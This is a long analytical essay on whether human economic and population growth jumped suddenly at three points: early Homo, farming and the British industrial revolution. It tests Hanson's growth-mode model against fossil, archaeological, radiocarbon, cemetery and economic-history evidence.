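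Fossils once seemed to show a sudden change. In 2000 Hawks and colleagues described *Homo erectus*, which they classed as early *Homo sapiens*, as sharply different from the ape-like australopithecines before it. Average brain volume rose from about 475 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus africanus* to about 860 in *Homo erectus*, which also had a larger body and longer legs. They attributed these changes to rapid evolution in a small, isolated group.

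Newer fossils make the break look less sharp. Five skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia belong to early *Homo erectus* but held brains no larger than those of the older-looking *Homo habilis*, and the skeletons found with them are short. Estimates of the adult height of the best-known skeleton, a boy from Turkana in Kenya, have fallen. *Australopithecus sediba*, which lived in southern Africa about two million years ago, combines a small brain with a fairly human-like hand. Hawks now writes that the early evolution of *Homo erectus* no longer looks like a sudden pulse.

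The date is no more certain, because Hanson's series only begins two million years ago. Stone tools are older, and the spread out of Africa came somewhat later. Some researchers would put the decisive change far later. In *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bentley and O'Brien (2012) find a turning point in the storage of information about 45,000 years ago, when cave art, ornaments and new tools of antler and stone multiplied in western Eurasia. They see none during the million and a half years in which people made the two-sided stone hand axe.

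A revolution that late would be a problem for Hanson, who treats the whole forager era as a single growth mode. *Testing My Growth Model* responds by citing a news report in *Science* on the archaeologists McBrearty and Brooks, who traced modern behaviour back some 300,000 years in Africa. According to the report, stone-tipped spears appeared 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and gaps in the record partly explain apparent revolutions. This is a good reply, but the record of two million years ago has far larger gaps than the record of 50,000 years ago, so the same caution applies even more to the earlier jump that Hanson wants to keep.

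The hand axes are a problem for him too. If human numbers doubled every 230,000 years, they rose about ninetyfold while people went on making much the same tool. Improvements in wood, hide or hunting technique, which leave little trace, could explain that growth, and so could migration into empty land. Growth may also have been slower for most of the period and faster towards its end.

### Candidate causes

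*The Growth Groove Game* lists some two dozen features that people have proposed as the key to human power, from fire and language to law and marriage. Its one rule for choosing among them is that a cause must fit the dates. The arrival of humans is dated so loosely that the rule excludes fewer candidates than it should, but it still excludes some, such as writing, which came much too late.

Brain size has the best fossil record. In living people the brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses at least 20% of the body's energy, so a larger brain had to bring benefits that outweighed its energy use. But the people of Dmanisi had reached Georgia with small brains, so the first great expansion of range did not require large ones. Larger brains may also have been partly a result of economic progress. *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy* (Chu 2024) models a population in which brains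 grow if their cognitive advantage outweighs the energy they use, and in which better hunting and gathering can help to set off that growth. The model shows only that this could have happened.

Cooking would have given people more energy from the same food. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that it began with *Homo erectus*, whose small teeth suited soft food. The direct evidence is later. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire inside a cave, at Wonderwerk in South Africa, are about a million years old, and hearths become common only after about 400,000 years ago. Unless someone finds much older hearths, the case for the early date depends on the anatomy that cooking is supposed to explain.

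Language leaves no fossils, and Bentley and O'Brien, who make it the first of their turning points, admit that its timing is poorly documented. Theorists can therefore choose a date that fits their theory. The evidence for larger social groups is not much better, since many estimates of ancient group size are inferred from brain size, a method that follows the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Hanson thinks both language and larger groups helped but isn't sure that either was necessary. He guesses that new mental features made it easier to pass on innovations through culture instead of genes.

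### Improvements that outlast their inventors

Suppose a forager finds a better way to fix a stone point to a shaft. If nobody copies her, the method dies with her. If others copy it carelessly, it disappears after a few generations, and somebody has to invent it again. If they copy it well, it is still in use when a descendant thinks of a better glue, and the next generation learns the method with the new glue. This gradual accumulation of improvements is called cumulative culture. Many animals learn from one another, but their improvements rarely accumulate. Bentley and O'Brien compare the process to a ratchet, because each improvement is kept until someone improves on it further.

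A small gain in accuracy can make a large difference. Suppose a band makes one useful improvement every twenty generations and has a 10% chance per generation of losing each one. An improvement then lasts ten generations on average and is usually lost before the next one arrives, so the band has half an improvement on average over the long run. If the chance of loss falls to 1%, an improvement lasts a hundred generations on average and the band accumulates about five, although its members are no more inventive. As losses approach zero, the stock of improvements keeps growing for as long as people keep inventing.

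This explains more than the other candidates do. It explains why growth continued, whereas a larger brain or cooking might have raised human numbers only once. It also explains how a modest change in learning could have had such large effects.

The dates fit less well. An unchanging hand axe could mean that people copied accurately, but it is poor evidence that improvements were building up. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools over 3.3 million years. They found a rapid rise in complexity only from about 600,000 years ago, when they think cumulative culture began. Perishable tools could have become more complex earlier. If they did not, cumulative culture, the strongest candidate cause, arrived more than a million years after the growth Hanson wants it to explain.

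### Did more people mean better tools?

Cumulative culture may also depend on how many people take part. In a model published in 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich assumed that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most copies fall short, but a few learners do better than their model, by luck or by a fruitful mistake. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

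*β* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *α*

where *α* is the typical loss in copying and *β* measures how much the copies vary. More learners mean more chances of a lucky improvement. If *α* is eight times *β*, skill rises in a population of more than about 1,700 and decays in a smaller one. Henrich applied this to Tasmania, where people gave up bone tools and fishing after rising seas had cut them off from Australia.

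In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found a similar pattern among ten island societies of Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing and shore-gathering tools, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relation is weak in one sense, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tool. Islands with more contact with others also seemed to have more kinds of tool.

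In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this argument for prehistoric foragers. They objected that people often learn from their parents instead of seeking out the best craftsman, and that most studies of recent hunter-gatherers find no link between population size and tools. Among foragers, the risk of going hungry often predicts complex tools better than population size does, because people in cold places with short growing seasons need elaborate equipment whatever their numbers. The sceptics have the stronger case for foragers, since their evidence comes from people who live by hunting and gathering, while Kline and Boyd's islanders grew much of their food. However, the sceptics' evidence comes only from the last few centuries.

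Hanson treats the period from two million years ago to 10,000 BC as a single mode of steady growth. The human population rose some 400-fold over that period in his series, so if more people had meant faster improvement, growth should have sped up. *The Growth Groove Game* explains the steady rate by supposing that larger populations explored more ideas but had already used the best-looking ones, and that these two effects roughly cancelled. Such a balance could hold for a while by coincidence, but Hanson gives no reason why it would hold for two million years.

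## Second case: farming

Farming is the largest of Hanson's three jumps, a roughly 250-fold acceleration that cut the doubling time from about 230,000 years to about 900. Hanson's estimate is based on Kremer's population figures, in which the change comes surprisingly late. People in the Middle East were cultivating plants about 11,500 years ago, but Kremer estimates that the world's population grew only from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC, a rate at which it would double every 15,500 years. Over the next five thousand years, it doubled about once every thousand years.

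The delay may come from a single guess about the population in 5000 BC. Other estimates run as high as 20 million. With that figure, population would have doubled about every 2,200 years before 5000 BC and every 1,600 years after, so most of the acceleration would have come with the first farms or earlier. Archaeologists have looked for the change in graves and dated remains, which do not depend on such guesses.

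### Why farmers multiplied

People can eat only a small part of what grows on most land, so a band of foragers needs a large territory. Farmers clear the land and fill it with plants they can eat. They sow seed from the plants they harvest, and this gradually produces crops with bigger grains that stay on the stalk. Their goats and cattle turn grass into milk and meat. Greater skill may lead foragers to wipe out their prey, but it leaves farmers with more of the species they eat. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) describes this as a change from predation to mutual benefit. Newberry gives typical densities of 0.1 people per square kilometre for foragers and 0.6 for farmers, though the forager figure is very uncertain and the ranges overlap.

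Higher yields per field mainly raised the number of people rather than the amount of food each person had, as Malthus's argument implies. Living standards depended on the balance of births and deaths. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first cereal farmers got no more calories from an hour's work than foragers did.

Suppose a valley feeds 100 foragers, the women have four children each, and the population is steady. The foragers then settle down and plant crops. The valley can now feed 600 people, and women have six children each. The population grows until poor food and crowd diseases kill enough people to stop the growth. Because women have more children than before, the death rate must also be higher when growth stops. The valley ends up with 600 people in worse health than the original 100, so we would expect early farmers to have shorter skeletons than foragers, as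 they did.

Settling down probably raised births in several ways. A woman who often moves camp has to carry her small children, which makes closely spaced births a burden, and she has less energy to spare for another pregnancy. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) attributes the rise in population to a change in women's energy balance, since settled women travelled less and ate more carbohydrate.

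### Births in the cemeteries

The French anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel looked for evidence of the rise in births in skeletons from cemeteries. He measured the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 among all those aged five or over, leaving out younger children because cemeteries often contain too few of them. This share is higher where births are high, even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same, because young people make up more of the living and therefore more of the dead.

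Bocquet-Appel compared cemeteries from different millennia by dating each one relative to the arrival of farming in its area. The blog post *A world full of children* describes his sample of 133 cemeteries in the northern hemisphere. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), he reports an abrupt rise in the share of young skeletons and infers about two more births per woman. He calls this change the Neolithic demographic transition. *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions* (2011) reports an abrupt rise in fertility from a larger set of 200 cemeteries.

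Sixty prehistoric American cemeteries provide similar evidence. According to Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006), the typical signal is a 20 to 30% rise in the share of immature skeletons over 500 to 700 years. The American cases are valuable because people there invented farming independently.

Downey and colleagues repeated the European analysis with 101 usable cemeteries. The median share of young skeletons rose from 16% before farming to 27% after, and the increase lasted about 720 years. But they found few cemeteries from the last foragers, and the margins of error are wide. Archaeologists can also misjudge a skeleton's age, and a single cemetery may have been used for centuries.

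A bigger difficulty is that a rise in births does not necessarily raise population growth, which also depends on deaths. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) used death rates from modern foragers to calculate how many births growth requires. At 4.11 births per woman, population grows 0.04% a year. At 4.15, it grows twice as fast. Two extra births per woman, with no change in deaths, would raise growth to roughly 1.6% a year. Population would then double every 45 years, and a thousand people would become billions within a millennium.

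Nothing like that happened, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births. Bocquet-Appel accepts this. In his model, births and deaths rise more or less together except at the start, and growth stays slightly above zero. The cemeteries are therefore good evidence that farming changed people's lives, but we cannot tell from them how much faster the population grew.

### Did foragers grow just as fast?

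Radiocarbon dating gives a more direct measure of population. Living things contain radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date charcoal, bones and seeds. If more people leave more hearths and rubbish, the number of dated remains from each century is a rough guide to how many people were alive. These counts give only relative population sizes, but that is enough to calculate a growth rate.

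Zahid and colleagues used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Each date has an error range, so they spread each one over the years it could fall in and added up the results. They also corrected for the loss of older remains, which have had longer to decay or wash away. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, when people there lived by foraging, the corrected curve rises by 0.041% a year, plus or minus 0.003 percentage points, which means it doubles every 1,700 years. Without the correction for lost remains, the rate is 0.053%.

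The long-run rate for Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming, was the same within the margins of error. So were the rates for North America as a whole and for Australia. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not speed up long-run growth, and that the world's climate or something in human biology caused the growth. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, calls their contribution compelling.

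If they are right, Hanson's second jump still happened, but farming did not cause it. A growth rate of 0.041% a year is well over a hundred times the average he estimates for the previous two million years. Growth cannot have been that fast for long before farming. If the population had grown at 0.04% a year to reach 4 million in 10,000 BC, it would have been only ten thousand in about 25,000 BC. Either growth sped up late in the ice age, or the population was recovering from an earlier fall.

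The evidence for equal growth is weaker than the close agreement suggests. People had reached the Americas not long before the Wyoming record begins, so part of the growth could have come from filling a new continent. Australia is a better comparison because people had lived there for tens of thousands of years and did not farm, but the Australian estimate has no published margin of error. Zahid and colleagues use the HYDE population series as an independent check, but its early figures are largely guesses. Downey and colleagues' European dates are evidence against equal growth, because the slope they fit to forager sites before farming arrived corresponds to growth of only about 0.012% a year.

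Counting radiocarbon dates would also hide the effect of farming, because a date from a forager camp counts as much as one from a village, where more people lived. From archaeological sites and descriptions of recent societies, Downey and colleagues estimate that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a forager one. If the true figure is five and the change from foraging to farming took 4,000 years, counting dates misses 0.04 percentage points of growth a year, as much as the whole rate that Zahid and colleagues measured. The population of European farmers would then have grown twice as fast as that of Wyoming's foragers. For this reason, a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* distrusts radiocarbon data from periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made.

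Newer studies have better safeguards but have not solved this problem. A 2025 study of the central Andes, *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, acknowledges that critics have attacked the method almost as widely as archaeologists have used it. The study drops imprecise dates and groups dates from the same site that fall close together, so that heavily excavated sites are not overcounted. But grouping may undercount towns, which would worsen the bias against farmers.

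Genetic evidence is inconclusive. Newberry cites a 2011 study in which populations grew five times as fast with farming as in earlier expansions of foragers, but other genetic studies place the main expansions before farming. Even a fivefold rise is much smaller than Hanson's 250-fold one, though Hanson compares farming with an average forager rate over two million years, which includes every decline and standstill.

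The Wyoming study establishes that foragers could sustain growth far above Hanson's forager rate for thousands of years. It is weaker evidence that farming made no difference, because its method would miss much of any difference farming made.

### Booms, busts and slow beginnings

Early farming populations in Europe grew and then declined. Downey and colleagues collected 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions and aligned them by when farming arrived in each region. Population grew by 0.172% a year for 420 years, roughly doubling, then shrank by 0.024% a year for about 840 years, losing about a fifth of its peak.

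Over the whole 1,260 years, net growth averaged about 0.04% a year, the same as Zahid and colleagues' long-run rate. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because farming could bring a burst of growth even if the average over the burst and its aftermath was close to the long-run rate. The agreement is not independent confirmation, since both studies draw on the same European research.

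Other regions show a similar pattern. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) uses 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity there began rising about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for a thousand years. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, looked for such declines almost worldwide. Their preliminary results show declines of different sizes and at different times in several separate regions, but not everywhere. Busts therefore probably depended on local conditions and were not inevitable after farming began.

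Some of the regional booms were also due to migration, which does not increase the world's population. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, fitted a model of two competing groups to radiocarbon dates from eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu. In Iberia and Denmark, farmers increased so fast that migrants most likely played a key part. In the model, farmers outnumber foragers after about 175 years in Iberia, 417 in Kyushu and 458 in Denmark. These figures are rough because each region had only 58 to 102 dates. An earlier study of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021), found that population growth changed markedly about a century after rice farming began.

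Change within a few centuries was possible because these farmers brought crops that others had already domesticated. Inventing farming took much longer. In the Middle East, domesticated cereals became dominant two or three thousand years after people first cultivated wild ones. People in Mexico had domesticated maize by about 9,000 years ago but did not depend on it until several thousand years later. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A model of long-term population growth* that people adopted farming slowly because growing a few plants to supplement wild food takes little effort at first, while intensive farming requires a lot of effort before it yields a return.

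Crops were adopted slowly, but by Hanson's standard even a transition of ten thousand years was sudden if foragers doubled every 230,000 years, as he estimates. The radiocarbon evidence undermines that estimate. Zahid and colleagues think foragers were already doubling every 1,700 years, in which case a transition that long was not sudden.

### From regional growth to a world total

No single date marks the start of farming-era growth. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, used a global radiocarbon database to look for one major shift in each of eight regions:

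| Region | Growth begins (years ago) | Major shift (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 |
| South America | about 7,000 | 4,500 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 |

The shifts are spread over eight thousand years, and one happened in Australia without farming. Within each period of growth, Lima and colleagues also find repeated waves, including eight in the Middle East. The exact dates are somewhat doubtful because the researchers fitted straight lines to the population measure itself instead of its logarithm. Steady exponential growth curves upwards on such a chart, so the test can find a shift even if the growth rate never changed.

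A simple example shows how staggered accelerations affect world growth. Eight regions start with equal populations and no growth. Every thousand years, one more region switches abruptly to growth of 0.1% a year. World growth is 0.1% multiplied by the share of people who live in growing regions. The last column assumes that each region stops growing once its population has risen tenfold.

| Years since the first region began | Regions that have begun | World growth if regions keep growing | World growth if each stops at tenfold |
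|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.013% | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 0.038% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.069% | 0.069% |
| 3,000 | 4 | 0.089% | 0.044% |
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.097% | 0.033% |
| 7,000 | 8 | 0.100% | 0.018% |

When regions keep growing, eight abrupt regional changes add up to one smooth bend in the world total. World growth gets close to its new rate after about 4,000 years, even though three regions have not yet begun farming, because most people already live in the regions that started early. On a chart covering two million years, the bend would look like a sharp corner. If all eight regions had begun together, the total would have changed just as abruptly as they did. We can therefore infer little from the shape of the world total about how abruptly each region changed.

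The first crops alone cannot account for the lasting rise in the growth rate in the last column. If farming had raised each region's population only once, world growth would have peaked and faded while farming was still spreading. To sustain growth of 0.04% or more for ten thousand years, farmers had to keep finding better crops, tools and methods, or new land.

### Why then, and why in several places?

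People began farming independently in at least six places: the Middle East, China, West Africa, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. All six began within roughly the last 12,000 years, although our species is about 300,000 years old. The three American cases are weak evidence of a common cause, since people had not lived in the Americas for long. The other three are stronger evidence. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in our species' history, the chance that both China and West Africa would begin in the same 12,000 years as the Middle East would be about 1 in 600, so something probably made farming more likely everywhere.

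The best candidate explanation is climate. During the ice age, the climate swung sharply over short periods, which would have ruined farmers whose crops suited the weather of a century earlier. About 11,700 years ago it became much steadier, warmer and wetter. Carbon dioxide in the air also increased, which helps plants grow. These changes reached every continent, so they can explain why people with no contact with one another took up farming in the same era. They also fit the finding that forager populations grew at similar rates, because wild plants benefited too. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* points out that foragers were also gradually eating more plants.

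A good climate was not enough by itself to start farming. There is no sign that anyone farmed during an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago. People in eastern North America and West Africa began farming only about five thousand years ago or a little later, long after the ice age ended.

Population pressure might explain the delay. People may have taken up the hard work of farming because there were too many of them to live on wild food. The archaeologists Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding tested this idea in *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016), using the area around the seven sites with the region's oldest domesticated plants. According to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016), population there nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. Domestication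 followed about 5,000 years ago. This order fits the theory, though a better climate or better foraging could have caused both the population growth and the interest in plants.

Downey and colleagues say that cemetery studies helped refute the theory, because forager numbers in Europe were not rising before farming. But farming reached Europe from the Middle East, so European graves are poor evidence about why people invented it. They can show only why foragers there adopted farming or gave way to people who already farmed.

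Pressure cannot explain the timing by itself either. A forager population can fill its territory within centuries, so people must have felt such pressure many times during the ice age. Freeman and colleagues combine pressure with climate and knowledge in one model. In simplified form, growth per person is

*r* − *S* × *p*/*K*

where *r* is the fastest possible growth, *p* the population, *K* the productivity of the land and *S* the cost of living together. When growth falls below some threshold, people feel the strain and adopt a method they already know about but have not bothered to use. Take *r* = 0.25, *S* = 1 and a threshold of 0.1. People change their methods when *p* reaches 0.15 times *K*. If the new method doubles *K*, growth jumps from 0.1 to 0.175 and then falls again as the population rises, until the next change. This produces the repeated waves that archaeologists find. If people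 do not notice the strain until growth has stopped altogether, the model needs swings in climate to push them into changing.

The model also needs a stock of unused knowledge, which foragers had plenty of time to build up. They had to know which seeds were edible, when they ripened and how to store them before planting was worth the trouble. Knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the shared timing, since separate peoples had no reason to learn enough within the same few thousand years. Most plausibly, many peoples already knew a great deal about plants when the climate steadied, and local pressure helped determine who farmed first.

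## Third case: industry

Industry is the best documented of the three cases. Large-scale industry began in Britain and spread from there. English records of wages, prices and harvests go back to the thirteenth century, parish registers cover births and deaths from about 1540, and Britain held its first census in 1801. If the acceleration was sudden, it should be visible in these records.

Many economists take it for granted that living standards were flat before industrialization. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) describe how that view became more absolute. John Maynard Keynes thought that living standards in some periods before 1700 had been 50% or even 100% higher than in others, but later authors wrote as though they had not changed at all.

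### Faster output first, richer people later

Maddison's estimates for the OECD split world product growth into population growth and growth in income per person. The last row of the table combines Roodman's figure for world product with population growth of about 1.2% a year.

| Period | World product, growth per year | Population | Income per person | Doubling time of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
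| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 0.27% | 0.05% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 23 years |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 19 years |

World product grew about twice as fast after 1500 as before, but more than four-fifths of that growth came from a rising population. Income per person began to rise noticeably only after 1820, and it has risen in every period since.

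Income per person easily passes the test for a sudden change. At its earlier growth rate of 0.05% a year, it would have taken about 1,400 years to double, but within a century of 1820 it was growing more than twenty times as fast. Total output, which Hanson measures, is harder to judge because the transition's start and end dates are uncertain. If the transition began in 1820 and was over by 1870–1913, it took well under half of the 220 years that world product had been taking to double. If it began around 1500 and ended only with the boom after 1950, it wasn't sudden, because it lasted about as long as the medieval economy took to double.

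A single average for 1500 to 1820 also hides any change within those three centuries. DeLong's capability index, which has an extra break at 1770, grows 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1770, three times its rate in the previous seven centuries. Its growth rate doubles after 1770, a century before its largest break.

The world figures mostly show how industry spread. Britain produced about 5% of world product in 1820, so if its growth had jumped overnight from 1% to 2% a year, world growth would have risen by only 0.05 percentage points. We have to look at Britain to find out whether industry itself began suddenly.

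### How the British jump shrank

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British output in which growth accelerated sharply during the industrial revolution. *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2000) describes how later work lowered those estimates. Nicholas Crafts found that Deane and Cole had adjusted incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index. Knick Harley found that an older index of industrial output, by Walther Hoffmann, gave far too much weight to cotton.

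Cotton's weight matters because its output rose about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most industries grew by 40 to 200%. If every other industry had doubled, total industrial output would have risen 3.3-fold with cotton at 6% of industry at the start, and 4.5-fold with cotton at 12%. Hoffmann's method had roughly the effect of doubling cotton's weight, because he assumed that industries without records had grown at the average rate of those with records.

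| Estimate | Output, 1760–1800 | Output, 1801–1831 | Productivity, 1760–1800 | Productivity, 1801–1831 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein (1981) | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Crafts (1985) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.35% |

The productivity columns show the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and land. In Crafts's figures for 1801 to 1831, labour grew 1.4% a year, capital 1.5% and land 0.4%. Weighted at about 50, 35 and 15%, they account for 1.3 points of the 2.0% growth in output, leaving 0.7 points as productivity growth.

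The revision also implies that Britain's economy was growing before the factories. If output rose more slowly to a known level in the nineteenth century, it must have started from a higher level in the eighteenth. On the revised figures, total output grew about 0.7% a year from 1700 to 1760 and 1.6% from 1760 to 1861. Faster population growth accounted for about 0.7 points of that 0.9-point increase. Growth in income per person rose only from 0.3% to 0.5% a year.

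Antràs and Voth checked the result with different records. If an economy gets more from the same inputs, the extra output must go to somebody as wages, profits or rent. They therefore added up the growth of real wages, returns on capital and land rents, weighting each by its share of income. They found that productivity growth was close to zero from 1770 to 1800 and faster from 1800 to 1830, much as Crafts and Harley had found. The comparison is a good check on the data but not on the assumptions, since both methods would be wrong by the same amount if markets were not competitive.

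Some historians dispute the slower figures. R. V. Jackson dated the speed-up in industrial output to the 1780s, and Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued that national totals leave out what was revolutionary, such as the changing work of women and children. Peter Temin argued that if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had improved, Britain would have imported most other manufactures, yet it went on exporting most of them. Crafts and Harley replied with a more flexible model of trade, in which slow progress concentrated in a few industries is consistent with those exports. The disputes are mostly about how large the acceleration was and which industries shared in it. Even the highest estimates in the table put the growth of British output below 3% a year.

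### Six centuries of English output

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) estimated national output from what farms and workshops produced in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*. For wheat, they multiplied the area under the crop by the yield and subtracted the seed. For oats and pulses, they also subtracted what working animals ate. The yields and the numbers of animals came from medieval estate accounts, inventories of dead farmers' goods and later farm accounts. The method involves much guesswork, especially for livestock, and the farm records have a gap between 1492 and 1553.

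They found that income per person grew 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double it, and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. Growth came in bursts, and the strongest ones before 1700 were during the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century. Gregory Clark, who worked from wages, rents and profits, found that incomes at the time of the industrial revolution were no higher than they had been four centuries earlier. These findings can't both be right, and they rest on largely different records.

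Total output looks quite different from output per person. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, quote the later, revised figures of Broadberry's group for England, in the prices of 1700. Multiplying the first two columns gives the third:

| Date | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1300s | 4.72 million | £6.07 | £29 million |
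| 1550s | 3.12 million | £8.26 | £26 million |
| 1700 | 5.20 million | £12.68 | £66 million |

Over the 250 years between the first two dates, people became 36% richer while England's total output, which is Hanson's measure, fell by a tenth. Incomes rose because fewer people were sharing the same land, as Malthus would have predicted, though it is striking that they stayed high for so long. Total output then grew about 0.6% a year until 1700, long before steam power mattered.

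Crafts and Mills also fitted straight trends with breaks to the yearly figures for income per person. In their fit, income per person grew 0.03% a year until 1663, 0.84% until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that. The Black Death raised the level of income but did not change the trend. By this estimate, the classic decades of the industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1820, fall in a slow period between two faster ones. The fast growth after 1663 is less impressive than it looks, though, because England's population was hardly growing at the time.

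Crafts and Mills picked their break dates by eye, starting from Broadberry's account of the period. Other researchers had earlier allowed exactly two breaks and put them in 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills use steps for income per person, but for total output, from the same set of national accounts, they prefer a smooth curve in which growth climbs gradually to a peak of 2.27% a year in 1857 and then eases off.

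By the early twentieth century the United States had overtaken Britain and had the highest income per person, according to Broadberry in *British Economic Growth and Development*. Incomes in the most advanced economies have grown at about 2% a year since 1900, so the growth rate at the frontier roughly doubled again after Britain's nineteenth-century rise. Broadberry thinks Britain's main advantage before that was that it had few periods of decline, so it kept the gains from its modest growth.

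### When did productivity start to grow?

A country can get richer per person because it has fewer people or because it has better methods. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two using wages and population in England from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly crowding on a fixed amount of land pushes wages down. They estimate it from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. The change in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s gives α = 0.70. If population doubles and productivity stays the same, wages should fall by 38%. If population doubles and wages *don't* fall, productivity must have risen by 62%.

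Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If methods had improved in between, the same number of workers would have earned more, so productivity growth over those three centuries must have been close to zero. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

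The most likely start date for productivity growth is about 1600, but this is uncertain. The simple model gives a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. Once it begins, growth in this model averages 4% per decade until 1810 and 19% per decade afterwards. The preferred model gives only 2% and 5% for the same two periods.

The large difference comes from capital and, above all, from land. Before steam, energy came from firewood, fodder and food, all of which need land. Britain in 1850 used more than ten times as much energy as in 1700, and coal supplied nearly all of the increase. In the preferred model, land's weight in production falls by about half between 1760 and 1860, and much of the growth that the simple model counts as productivity is attributed to a change in the structure of the economy. This choice of label affects how large the second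 step in *productivity* looks, but not how fast output grew.

The second step is also partly built into the model. Bouscasse and his co-authors let the data choose the first break but fixed the second at 1810 in advance. An earlier draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* had growth of 3% per decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The finding of no growth before about 1600 and slow growth afterward is therefore firmer than the model's dating of the industrial acceleration. That finding still depends on wages reflecting what workers produced. If employers gradually lost the power to hold wages down, the model would wrongly count the resulting wage increases as rising productivity.

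The model also explains why early industrial workers gained so little. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was rising. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains.

### Constant percentages or constant amounts?

All of these trends assume that between breaks the economy grows by a constant percentage. Philippon thinks productivity instead grows by constant amounts, and he applied this rule to Britain before 1914. He had no direct measure of productivity, so he derived one from income per person by assuming that working hours and capital's share of income never changed. He calls these assumptions heroic, and hours probably did rise. With productivity in 1890 set at 1, his measure stays at 0.4 until 1650, then rises by 0.0014 a year until about 1830 and by 0.0058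 a year after that.

Just after 1830, when the productivity level was about 0.7, the larger increment meant growth of 0.8% a year. By 1913 the level was higher, so the same increment meant growth of only about 0.5%. If Philippon is right, the larger increment lasts after a break, but percentage growth falls as the level rises. Productivity can then grow at a steady percentage over centuries only if new breaks keep arriving. He estimates the chance of a break at about 0.5 to 1% in any year. Output per worker slows less than productivity does, because firms also add capital.

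Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested whether American productivity since 1890 had grown by constant amounts or constant percentages. They repeatedly used each rule to forecast productivity ten years ahead, and scored it by how much probability it had given to the actual outcome. The scores were inconclusive up to 1960. By 2022 they favoured constant amounts so strongly that even someone who began convinced of constant percentages should have changed their mind. The constant-amount rule also did better in most of 23 countries. Jones and colleagues claim only that it is a useful approximation, and the test would not exclude rules between the two.

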